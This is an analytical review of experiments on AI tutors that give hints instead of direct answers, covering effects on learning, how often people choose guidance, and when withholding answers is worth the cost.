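Compared with books and notes, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores, with an estimated loss of 0.4 points and a margin of error from about three points worse to two points better. GPT Tutor therefore avoided most or all of the harm from GPT Base, but there is no sign that students learned more from it than from books and notes. These exam results are a good reason for schools that have decided to use AI to prefer GPT Tutor, but not a reason for other schools to adopt it.

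Practice scores may also have risen partly because students could check their answers with GPT Tutor and keep trying until it confirmed one, which they couldn't do in the exam.

Students misjudged what they had learned. Those who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better than they would have without it.

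### Hints or accuracy?

GPT Tutor was less direct than GPT Base, but it was also more accurate. Its instructions included teachers' notes on each problem, which gave the correct solution, common student mistakes and how to respond to them. GPT Base received only the problem. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The difference in exam scores could therefore come from the hints, the better information or both.

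Bastani and colleagues argue that the harm came from copying rather than from the chatbot's errors. On problems where GPT Base often made logical errors, students did worse in practice but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem, as they should have if its faulty reasoning had misled them. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although students should find them easier to spot. Both patterns suggest that students were copying answers without reading them closely. Such copying is overreliance, because students handed in the chatbot's wrong answers as work that counted towards their grades.

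These comparisons don't rule out that GPT Base's errors contributed to the lower exam scores. For problems it always answered correctly, the estimated harm to exam scores was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. A fourth group, using a chatbot that had the teachers' solutions and gave them out on request, could have settled whether errors played a part.

### Performance after an always-correct assistant

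In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of direct answers. They gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem so that people who asked for an answer would get the right one. They recruited 1,222 adults in the United States for three experiments, which involved solving fraction problems or answering reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college-admission test.

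One group had the assistant in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The control group worked alone throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows how the two groups did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: no AI |
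|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the assistant solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though the difference in Experiment 2 could be due to chance.

Experiment 1 probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 controls, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions than the remaining AI group. In Experiment 2, they excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had the assistant. Exclusion rates were then similar in both groups, and the gap in problems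 solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

Since the assistant had the correct solutions, its mistakes are unlikely to explain these results. That supports Bastani and colleagues' view that copying by itself can harm learning. The simplest explanation is that the control group got more practice. Liu and colleagues suggest two other reasons why people gave up sooner. Working alone may feel slow and difficult right after getting answers in seconds, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

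The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants reached the final problems immediately after losing access to the assistant. We therefore don't know whether the harm would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

### Did hints protect people?

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most had asked for answers, but some had asked for hints or clarification. The last column of the table shows how the share of problems they solved changed from the first test to the last three problems.

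| Reported use | Share of AI group | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group, no AI | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for hints later solved about as many problems as the control group, and 11 percentage points more than people who took answers. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been people who do well alone anyway, so the result doesn't show that hints prevented the harm.

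The people who reported not using the assistant show how much these choices can matter. They scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though most of them had never sent the assistant a message. The assistant's help can't explain their lead, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Their scores on the first test didn't show this advantage, perhaps because that test had only three easy problems.

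Random assignment makes it possible to work out what different assumptions would imply. The control group should have included about the same proportions of people who would have asked for answers, asked for hints or ignored the assistant. Suppose the people who would have ignored it solved 89% of the final problems in either group. The control group's average of 77% then fits several possibilities, including these two:

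| | Hint-seekers, if they had worked alone | Effect of hints | Answer-takers, if they had worked alone | Effect of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints did harm | 80% | −4 points | 73% | −8 points |
| Hints helped | 70% | +6 points | 78% | −13 points |

Direct answers do harm in both cases. They would have done no harm only if the hint-seekers had solved about 99% of the problems by themselves. These calculations ignore chance variation, but they suggest that Experiment 2 provides much better evidence that answers hurt than that hints help. To measure the effect of hints, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only hints. Liu and colleagues call the effect of such an assistant an open question.

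### Productive struggle

The main argument for hints is that people learn by working on problems they can't yet solve easily. Researchers call this effort *productive struggle* when it leads to understanding. Withholding the answer may make people struggle, but what they learn depends on whether the help they get lets them make progress.

A very small hint may be worse than a large one. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people solved logic puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, then alone for another eight. One version of the AI revealed the position of one object on request, and another revealed three. Both were always right. Participants could ask for help once per puzzle, and doing so took a small amount off their score.

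In the final phase, people who had been able to reveal three positions did about as well as those who had no AI, while those who had been able to reveal only one did somewhat worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that asking for one position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and sometimes the clues had already given that position.

This evidence is weak. The paper calls the decline significant, but its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants with the one-position version also asked for help on only 22% of the puzzles on average, so the interruptions are unlikely to have done much harm. Revealing a position also gives away part of the answer, whereas a tutor's hint might teach a method that works on the next puzzle.

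The average for the three-position version also combines different results for stronger and weaker participants. Wu and colleagues split people by their performance in the first phase. In the last phase, the stronger half placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute after using the three-position version, and the weaker half placed 2.63. In the condition without AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. Weaker participants asked for help more often and sooner, which may have left them with less practice. But the researchers tested the gap between the two halves separately for each condition, and did not report whether the AI had significantly widened it.

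Wu and colleagues also compared people by how much they chose to use the AI. They matched 24 heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, with people who had performed similarly in the first phase but never asked. In the last phase, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while those who never asked placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as similar people who never asked. Matching makes the groups more alike in initial skill but can't remove other differences. For example, someone who got bored halfway through might ask for more help and also do worse at the end, even if the help did no harm.

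Wu and colleagues cite *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study of programming, as evidence that people keep learning when they think about the AI's help, but not when they simply delegate the work. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples.

### A coach for programmers

In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues built LeetCoach, a programming assistant based on the idea of productive struggle. They instructed an open language model, Gemma 3, never to give a full solution, even if the user demanded one. LeetCoach asked questions such as which data structure might help. When a program failed, it discussed why the approach might not work but did not correct the code.

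Nineteen students each solved three programming problems and could chat with LeetCoach only during the second. The nine novices improved only slightly while they had its help, but did much better on the third problem and nearly caught up with the ten advanced students. This is consistent with the idea that working through a problem with hints helps people solve later ones.

However, the students might have improved just as much without LeetCoach. All three problems were on the same topic, so the first two were practice for the third, and the study had no control group to measure the effect of practice alone. The problems also may not have been equally hard, since no expert had checked. The gains were not statistically significant, and the advanced students started with scores above 80%, so they had less room to improve.

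The platform also had a button that used a language model to turn rough ideas into working Python code. The researchers limited the chat, but not this button, to the second problem, so students may still have had some AI help in the "unassisted" tests.

### Guidance after a mistake

The largest test of step-by-step guidance found a small benefit. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised fractions with educational software for one 50-minute lesson. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version with an AI tutor called Numi. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, students with the ordinary software could read a worked example after a mistake, while Numi took its students through the solution step by step and responded to their work.

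After a mistake, half the students in each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly on the same skill before they could move on, a rule known as mastery learning. All students took a test a week later.

Numi slowed students down, and they attempted fewer questions. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer. On the delayed test, students who had both Numi and the mastery rule scored about three percentage points higher than students with the ordinary software. The mastery rule alone did not improve scores.

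This is better evidence of learning than an exam at the end of the lesson, because students had a week to forget. The comparison is also close to guidance versus direct answers, since the ordinary software offered a complete solution. But the gain was only marginally significant and came mainly from the easiest questions, which were most like the ones students had practised. Students showed no sign of being able to apply what they had learned to harder problems.

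Numi's guidance also came after students had tried the problem and got it wrong. The results don't show whether the same steps would help someone who asked for them before trying, as people often do with a chatbot.

People can also learn from complete solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which worked solutions from ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. This suggests that seeing a complete solution isn't enough to cause the harm Liu and colleagues found. People may learn from a solution if they study it, but not if they use it to get past a problem quickly.

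### Tutors in university courses

Longer studies in real courses could show whether these benefits accumulate, but several of them can't separate the effect of guidance from other differences. American Science's *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason* describes a trial of Macro Buddy, a chatbot for a macroeconomics course. Its designers based it on the course's lectures, slides and homework, and made it tutor students instead of giving them answers. After the first exam, they randomly assigned each of four class sections to study in a different way: alone or in groups, with or without Macro Buddy.

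Students who combined Macro Buddy with group discussion earned higher exam scores than those who studied alone, according to App State (2026), the university of one of Macro Buddy's designers. But that comparison changes two things at once, so the benefit could come from the discussion. Fortune (2026) reports that students who studied in groups without Macro Buddy improved less than the others, which suggests that discussion alone was not enough to produce the benefit.

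However, only one class section used each way of studying, so any other difference between the sections, such as an early meeting time or a few unusually keen students, could have distorted the exam results. Random assignment balances such differences when there are many classes, as in the Turkish trial, but not when there are only four. The Macro Buddy trial also had no chatbot that gave direct answers, so the results can't show whether it mattered that Macro Buddy tended not to give them.

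In a smaller study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask looked at 32 students who had an AI tutor in their homework software. Students who used more of its hints made more attempts at each question but did not get higher homework or exam scores. The hints may still have helped, because students chose when to ask for them. Struggling students may have asked for more and done better than they would have without any.

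Random assignment of individual students gives clearer evidence about access to AI, though not necessarily about guidance. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use only after some independent reading, or a textbook with an AI tutor they could use at any time. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 59th percentile. This gain contrasts with the results in the Turkish school.

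Getting students to use AI may not be enough to improve their results. In *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), a trial in an econometrics course in Chile, encouraging students to use a study assistant increased reported use but did not improve their midterm scores. In a later trial involving Hamsa Bastani, students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam when an algorithm chose problems to suit their progress than when they followed a fixed sequence. Knowledge at Wharton reports that both groups had the same AI tutor, so the gain came from the choice of problems.

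### Correct beliefs without lasting skill

An assistant can correct people's mistakes without teaching them to avoid new ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again and then judged new items alone.

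The chatbot searched the web and tried to persuade participants who were wrong. The researchers had removed the items it misjudged in testing, so it was reliable on the rest. After the conversations, participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate on the same items than before. They did not improve on new items without the chatbot. By the last session, their accuracy on the items that followed the conversations was 15.3 points lower than in the first, almost entirely because they recognised fewer fakes.

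Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot. But everyone in the study used it, so we can't tell how they would have done over the same month without it. They may have become tired or bored. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten for failing attention checks. The study is good evidence that the conversations did not build lasting skill, but weaker evidence that they damaged it.

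The researchers then looked for features of the conversations that correlated with better detection of fakes. When the chatbot asked more guiding questions, participants tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) but better on new items afterwards (0.29, p = 0.047). This would fit the idea of productive struggle, but the researchers examined many kinds of conversational move, so a correlation this strong could easily appear by chance.

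Guiding questions also correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well participants did before the conversations. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions taught people something they carried into later sessions. The chatbot may instead have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes, since it had less to correct. Questions about participants' confidence were associated with lower accuracy on new fakes afterwards (a correlation of −0.42).

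## Do people use guidance when a direct answer is available?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided whether people got guidance or answers, but ordinary users choose for themselves, and many seem to prefer answers. In the fraction experiment that let people ask the assistant for either, 61% of those with access said they used it mainly for answers. The effect of guidance in daily life therefore depends on how often people choose it as well as on how well it works.

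### Chess players with a reveal button

For *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 chess-club members through 12 weeks of training on an app. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the app, describes how it worked. Members played against a chess engine matched to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted them that there was a best move without revealing it. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or showed them the move and explained why it mattered.

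The researchers randomly assigned some players to get only these alerts and others to get the alerts plus a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it. The experiment therefore tested what happens when people who already have guidance (the alerts) can also get a direct answer (the button).

Players who had only the alerts improved by 64%, while players who also had the button improved by 30%, according to *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers. Knowledge at Wharton reports that tests several weeks after the training still showed a gap. The button helped players win practice games at first, but the alerts-only group eventually caught up in those games.

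Players' use of the button rose from about five times per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Many knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that when players with the button were asked what kind of training they would want in future, 40% chose "no tips", the most popular option. Glessmer suspects they wanted to remove the temptation. But "no tips" would presumably also remove the alerts, so some may simply have disliked being helped.

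These players also had more reason than most people to resist using the button, because they had trained for at least a year before the study and could earn bonuses of up to $150. Having the button reduced learning less for those who had spent more hours a week on chess beforehand, but they still learned less than similar players without it. It reduced learning about as much for stronger players as for beginners.

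Part of the gap may come from less practice, because players with the button played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that would cut a 64% gain to about 49%, which explains less than half of the difference. The researchers attribute much of the rest to requests in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. But players chose when to use the button, so those who gave up on manageable positions may also have differed in other ways.

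INSEAD Knowledge advises designers not to give users unlimited control over when they get help. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the button changed both who controlled the help and how much it revealed. A third group that could request alerts at any time, but never the move itself, would have shown whether control is harmful when the help is limited to alerts. The study also measured how well people played alone, not whether they would notice a bad suggestion from the engine.

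### A programming assistant with optional guardrails

Many universities give students assistants with *guardrails*, instructions to explain and hint without revealing the solution. If the guardrails are too strict, students may switch to an ordinary chatbot, where their teachers can't see what they do. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) therefore built an assistant whose guardrails students could turn off, and observed 885 students using it for three tasks in an introductory programming course.

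The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, explained concepts but would not write or correct code. Once students had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button to get a full answer. The course staff openly allowed them to use it.

Half the students never pressed the button to open the solution. Another 18% used it for one task, 18% for two and 14% for all three. Students opened the solution about a third of the time overall, but the rate depended on the task. It was 39% for writing a function that checks whether a number is prime, 17% for finding a small bug in a function that looks for repeated values, and 38% for a harder bug involving the edges of a grid. This suggests that many students decided task by task instead of always taking the quickest route.

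Students who avoided the solution mostly said that they would learn more without it or wanted the satisfaction of solving the problem. Others found the guarded chatbot's help sufficient, and some felt that looking would be cheating even though it was allowed. Students who looked most often did so because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. One student used the solution to work backwards from the answer, which could be a good way to learn. Others were curious, short of time or, by their own account, lazy, and one student asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy".

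About half of the students who started after the first day used the button, compared with 35% of those who started on the first day. Students who started on the last day were no more likely to use it than most others, although some students blamed the deadline.

Students who opened all three solutions averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who opened none. Students who opened one or two did as well as those who opened none. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to open all three, probably because they needed more help. The lower scores therefore don't show that the solutions harmed students.

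The study's design may have made guidance less appealing. The guarded version didn't receive the text of the problem, so students had to explain the task themselves. The version behind the button received everything, so some students may have used it to get a better-informed assistant rather than a finished answer. The first task also told students to ask the chatbot to write the function, a request it would refuse. However, the figures may undercount solution-seeking, because students had a week to finish and could have used ChatGPT without the researchers knowing. The three tasks together were worth only 0.1% of the course grade, which gave students little reason to cheat or to try hard.

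### Study modes in commercial chatbots

In 2025, OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic added learning mode to Claude, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. In these modes, the chatbot is meant to ask questions and work through a problem in steps before giving an answer. Students who become impatient can leave the mode or ask an ordinary chatbot the same question.

The "See Solution" button is a similar switch, but guidance was the default for Kapoor and colleagues' students, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives direct answers unless the user turns guidance on. People often keep the default setting, so the share who use guidance in a commercial chatbot may well be lower than the half who stayed with it in the programming course.

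Preferring a direct answer isn't always a mistake. Someone who needs a formula for a one-off calculation may not want to learn how to derive it. People rated forced pauses as more complex than immediate explanations, and would probably avoid the pauses too if they could turn them off.

### When the tutor won't give the answer

Even without an answer button, people can ignore the tutor's guidance. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that works alongside the exercises on the learning site Khan Academy and coaches students instead of giving them answers. According to Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, the two-year trial randomly assigned low-performing students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee to use Khan Academy during the school day.

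Almost all students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were just answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A draft of the paper by Oreopoulos and Low reportedly found that students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers.

Students' learning gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. This result is weak evidence of how much the tutor's guidance would help someone who followed it, because students so rarely had a real conversation with the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that keen students can already get good tutoring from the technology, but that most students don't use it that way.

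Pupils may spend little time on a learning platform even when schools set aside time for it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI literacy platform for elementary-school pupils. Nearly half of those assigned to use it independently never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. A human tutor in the room to keep pupils engaged added one to four minutes.

### A chatbot for courses at the University of Maryland

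In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI tutor before offering it to all students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add the tutor to their course pages. The tutor used GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected.

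Students with access to the tutor got lower grades. Among sections of the same course, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, it was 0.29 standard deviations, but significant only at the 10% level. Students with access also participated less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations among sections of the same course. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for other students.

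*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) describes a trial in which instructors could choose between a direct mode, which answered questions immediately, and a tutoring mode, which guided students towards the answer. The direct mode was the default, and only two instructors ended the term in tutoring mode. The trial therefore tested access to a chatbot that mostly gave answers, rather than comparing guidance with direct answers. It also suggests that instructors, like students, may not choose guidance when they have to switch it on.

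Students' requests fit the same pattern. About 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% involved practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The largest category includes both "What is the answer to question 4?" and "Why does this method work?", so it doesn't show how many students were copying.

### Can the tutor have caused the lower grades?

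Such large effects are hard to explain when so few students used the tutor. Bartanen, an education professor, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Students in most courses barely used it.

Suppose that the tutor affected only the students who used it, and that 15% used it in the sections of the same course. Dividing each estimated effect by 0.15 gives the change that those students must have experienced:

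| Outcome, among sections of the same course | Average effect of access (standard deviations) | Implied effect on users (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 | −2.5 |
| Course pages viewed | −0.37 | −2.5 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 | −3.4 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 | −6.0 |

A chatbot that many students opened only once can't plausibly have caused a fall of 2.5 standard deviations, which would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a page with advice for instructors, also notes that the findings held for students who had access to the tutor but did not use it.

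So something else must be at least part of the cause. With only 30 instructors, one group could by chance have had more strict graders or more instructors who rely on online quizzes. Instructors with the tutor might have changed how they taught, or seeing it on the course page might have encouraged students to use other AI tools. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that students also had access to private AI tools, so low use of the university's tutor doesn't mean low use of AI. The provost told Palmer that the study produced no clear findings, and the university has not yet made the tutor more widely available.

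In a survey, students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they now asked their instructors fewer questions. That could be a drawback if they would have learned more by talking with an instructor. But the difference could also reflect which students chose to use the tutor.

### Step-by-step help in Arizona schools

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, a maths practice website available to about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Its AI tutor gave step-by-step help by text, voice and virtual whiteboard. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end maths test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. That would move an average student to about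 the 54th percentile.

The higher scores don't show that the Goblins tutor worked, because nobody randomly assigned students to use it. Teachers decided whom to give problems to, and students who kept up with the work may have been more motivated. Even students with the same earlier test scores can differ in how hard they are willing to work this year, and harder-working students would probably do better with or without the tutor.

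Half the students solved at least two problems a week in Goblins, perhaps because their teachers assigned the problems. Barshay contrasts this with a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers recommend. But two problems a week is not much, and only 6% of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

### Why optional guidance has a weaker effect

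Experiments that give people only guidance estimate what it does when they can't get a direct answer from the same assistant. If people can leave, the average effect shrinks in proportion to how much they use it:

- Average effect = share of people who turn guidance on × share of their questions for which they leave it on × effect while it is on

In a hypothetical example, compulsory guidance lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept from 50% to 30%, a fall of 20 percentage points. If guidance is optional and 40% of people use it for half their questions, the average fall is only four points (0.4 × 0.5 × 20).

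Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the people who choose guidance benefit as much as everyone else would. Suppose the 40% who turn it on are careful people who would have accepted only 35% of wrong answers without it. If guidance lowers their rate to 30%, the average fall across all users is two points. People may also stop using guidance when it would help them most, as the chess players seem to have done when they revealed moves they could have found themselves.

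People who use guidance may differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of guidance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that this problem remains even when researchers randomly assign access to an assistant, because people still choose how to use it. For example, people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) later got 3.42 items right per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. The help may have slowed their learning, or they may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

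That experiment also randomly varied the price participants paid to ask for help, which makes it easier to separate the effect of asking from differences in ability. If people who face a low price ask more often and then do worse alone than people who face a high price, differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap, because the prices were assigned at random. Researchers could study guidance in the same way by randomly varying how easy it is to get the answer, such as with one click, after two attempts or after a short wait.

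Compulsory guidance does not help every student, though. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week trials in high-school physics. In the first, with 121 students, AI help was compulsory. Low achievers who received AI-written hints improved by 0.67 standard deviations, while high achievers did not improve and became worse at managing their own learning. In the second, with 266 students, help was available on demand. High achievers' results improved by 0.38 standard deviations, and low achievers became less autonomous.

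These results suggest that weaker students benefit from automatic guidance and that stronger students benefit from choosing when to get it. But the evidence comes from small subgroups in two separate experiments, and in the chess study, stronger players handled the button no better than beginners.

Guidance can also be automatic without being constant. In the fractions trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, the AI tutor Numi gave guidance after students made mistakes. In another trial, Khanmigo gave it only when students asked, which they rarely did. The trials differed in other ways, but students are probably more likely to use guidance that appears when they need it than guidance they have to seek out.

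Advice can also change how people use an assistant, even when they are free to use it as they like. After giving students general encouragement before the midterm, the researcher in the Chilean econometrics course advised them on how to use the assistant for learning. Their conversations with it became more like tutoring sessions, and their performance on the final exam improved.

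## When is holding back the answer worth the cost?

Even among people who use guidance willingly, some will miss a right answer that the assistant could have given them, and most will spend longer on the question. Whether the errors that guidance prevents justify these drawbacks depends mainly on how often the assistant is right when the user disagrees with it.

### The break-even point

Take questions with two options on which the user and the assistant disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of these disagreements in which the assistant is right. Users end up right when they follow good advice or reject bad advice:

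- Final accuracy on disagreements = a × RLR + (1 − a) × RSR

Guidance usually raises RSR (bad advice rejected) and lowers RLR (good advice followed). It improves accuracy only if:

- (1 − a) × gain in RSR > a × loss in RLR

Guidance improves accuracy on disagreements only when a is below gain / (gain + loss). If guidance raises RSR by 15 points and lowers RLR by 5, that threshold is 15/20, or 0.75. At a = 0.9, users gain 1.5 points by rejecting more of the AI's errors but lose 4.5 by missing more of its corrections, so accuracy on disagreements falls by 3 points.

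The table uses the same gain and loss throughout. The last column shows how many times worse following bad advice must be than rejecting good advice for guidance to break even.

| Assistant right in disagreements (a) | Change in accuracy on disagreements | Break-even ratio of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +5 points | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | −3 points | 3 |
| 0.95 | −4 points | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | −4.8 points | 33 |

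If both errors are equally harmful, guidance that lowers RLR by five points can't be worthwhile once a passes about 0.95, because RSR can't rise by more than 100 points. With a very reliable assistant, guidance is therefore worthwhile only if it leads users to reject almost no additional good advice.

Based on the changes Bo and colleagues measured when they withheld answers, the break-even would be about 0.70 for the logic questions and 0.31 for the jars at the middle threshold. These figures are rough because they come from small differences. Both tasks also had more than two possible answers, so people who rejected bad advice could still be wrong.

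The value of *a* also depends on the user. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the user's, *a* is 0.9 for someone who is guessing, 0.79 for someone who is right 70% of the time, and 0.5 for someone as accurate as the assistant. The same guidance could therefore help an expert but make a beginner less accurate, even though it is usually meant for beginners. If users tend to fail on the same questions as the assistant, they can correct it less often, which raises *a* further.

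### Harm, time and learning

When the stakes are high, whether guidance is better than a direct answer depends on whether following bad advice or rejecting good advice would do more harm. Someone unsure whether a bill is fraudulent loses far more by following bad advice and paying a fraudster than by ignoring good advice and paying a real bill a day late. But if an assistant correctly advises a person with chest pain to go to hospital, rejecting the advice is the dangerous mistake. Leaving that person to work this out from a list of symptoms would be hard to justify, even with a mediocre assistant.

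Guidance also takes time on every question, including those on which the user would have agreed with the assistant anyway. The full comparison is:

- Net benefit = value of the change in accuracy + value of learning − cost of the extra time

Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 30% of questions, a is 0.6, and guidance has the same effects as before. Accuracy rises by 3 points on disagreements and 0.9 points overall. If each mistake costs $10, the gain is worth 9 cents per question, or about 11 seconds for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. If guidance takes an extra 30 seconds, it costs that person 25 cents and isn't worth it. If each mistake costs $1,000, guidance is worth up to 18 extra minutes per question.

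Guidance can become worthwhile if users learn from it. If working through 50 of the $10 questions prevents one $10 mistake later, the learning is worth 20 cents per question, enough to make 30 seconds of guidance slightly worthwhile. But this benefit depends on the guidance teaching something and the user facing similar problems again. In the Turkish trial, for example, students who used the hint-giving tutor showed no sign of learning more than those who used books and notes.

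### Assistants that outperform the people checking them

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and order tests. They tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Park Jeong-min's *Better Than a Doctor* (2026), a Korean news report, the system diagnosed 83% correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency-department cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

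These figures give a rough value for a. Physicians with references were wrong on 64% of the difficult cases, and the AI was wrong on 17%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI was right in about 90% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. Even if they never failed on the same case, the share would be 79% (64 / 81). Both values are above the break-even of 0.75 in the example.

However, Park relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams, not generalists, normally handle such cases. Specialists and teams would presumably be right more often, which would lower a. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients. Because the figures compare the AI alone with physicians alone, they don't show how many of the AI's mistakes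 a physician would catch, with or without guidance.

Such results could mean that holding back answers is becoming a bad policy. As assistants improve, users move further down the table, where they lose more by missing good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice. A physician who has to work out a diagnosis from the AI's hints will sometimes miss one that the AI had right, and the patient will be harmed.

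But a good record can make people less vigilant, as Jones and colleagues found, and the errors that remain may be harder to notice. If so, users may accept nearly all of them.

Total harm can fall even if users catch a smaller share of an assistant's errors, provided the assistant makes far fewer of them. Suppose one assistant is wrong on 20% of questions and its users catch half of those errors, so they accept 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. A better assistant is wrong on 1%, and its users catch only a tenth of the errors, so they accept 0.9 per 100. For the better assistant to cause more harm, people would have to use it much more or trust it with more serious decisions. If they asked it 20 times as many questions, for example, they would accept 18 wrong answers for every 10 they accepted before.

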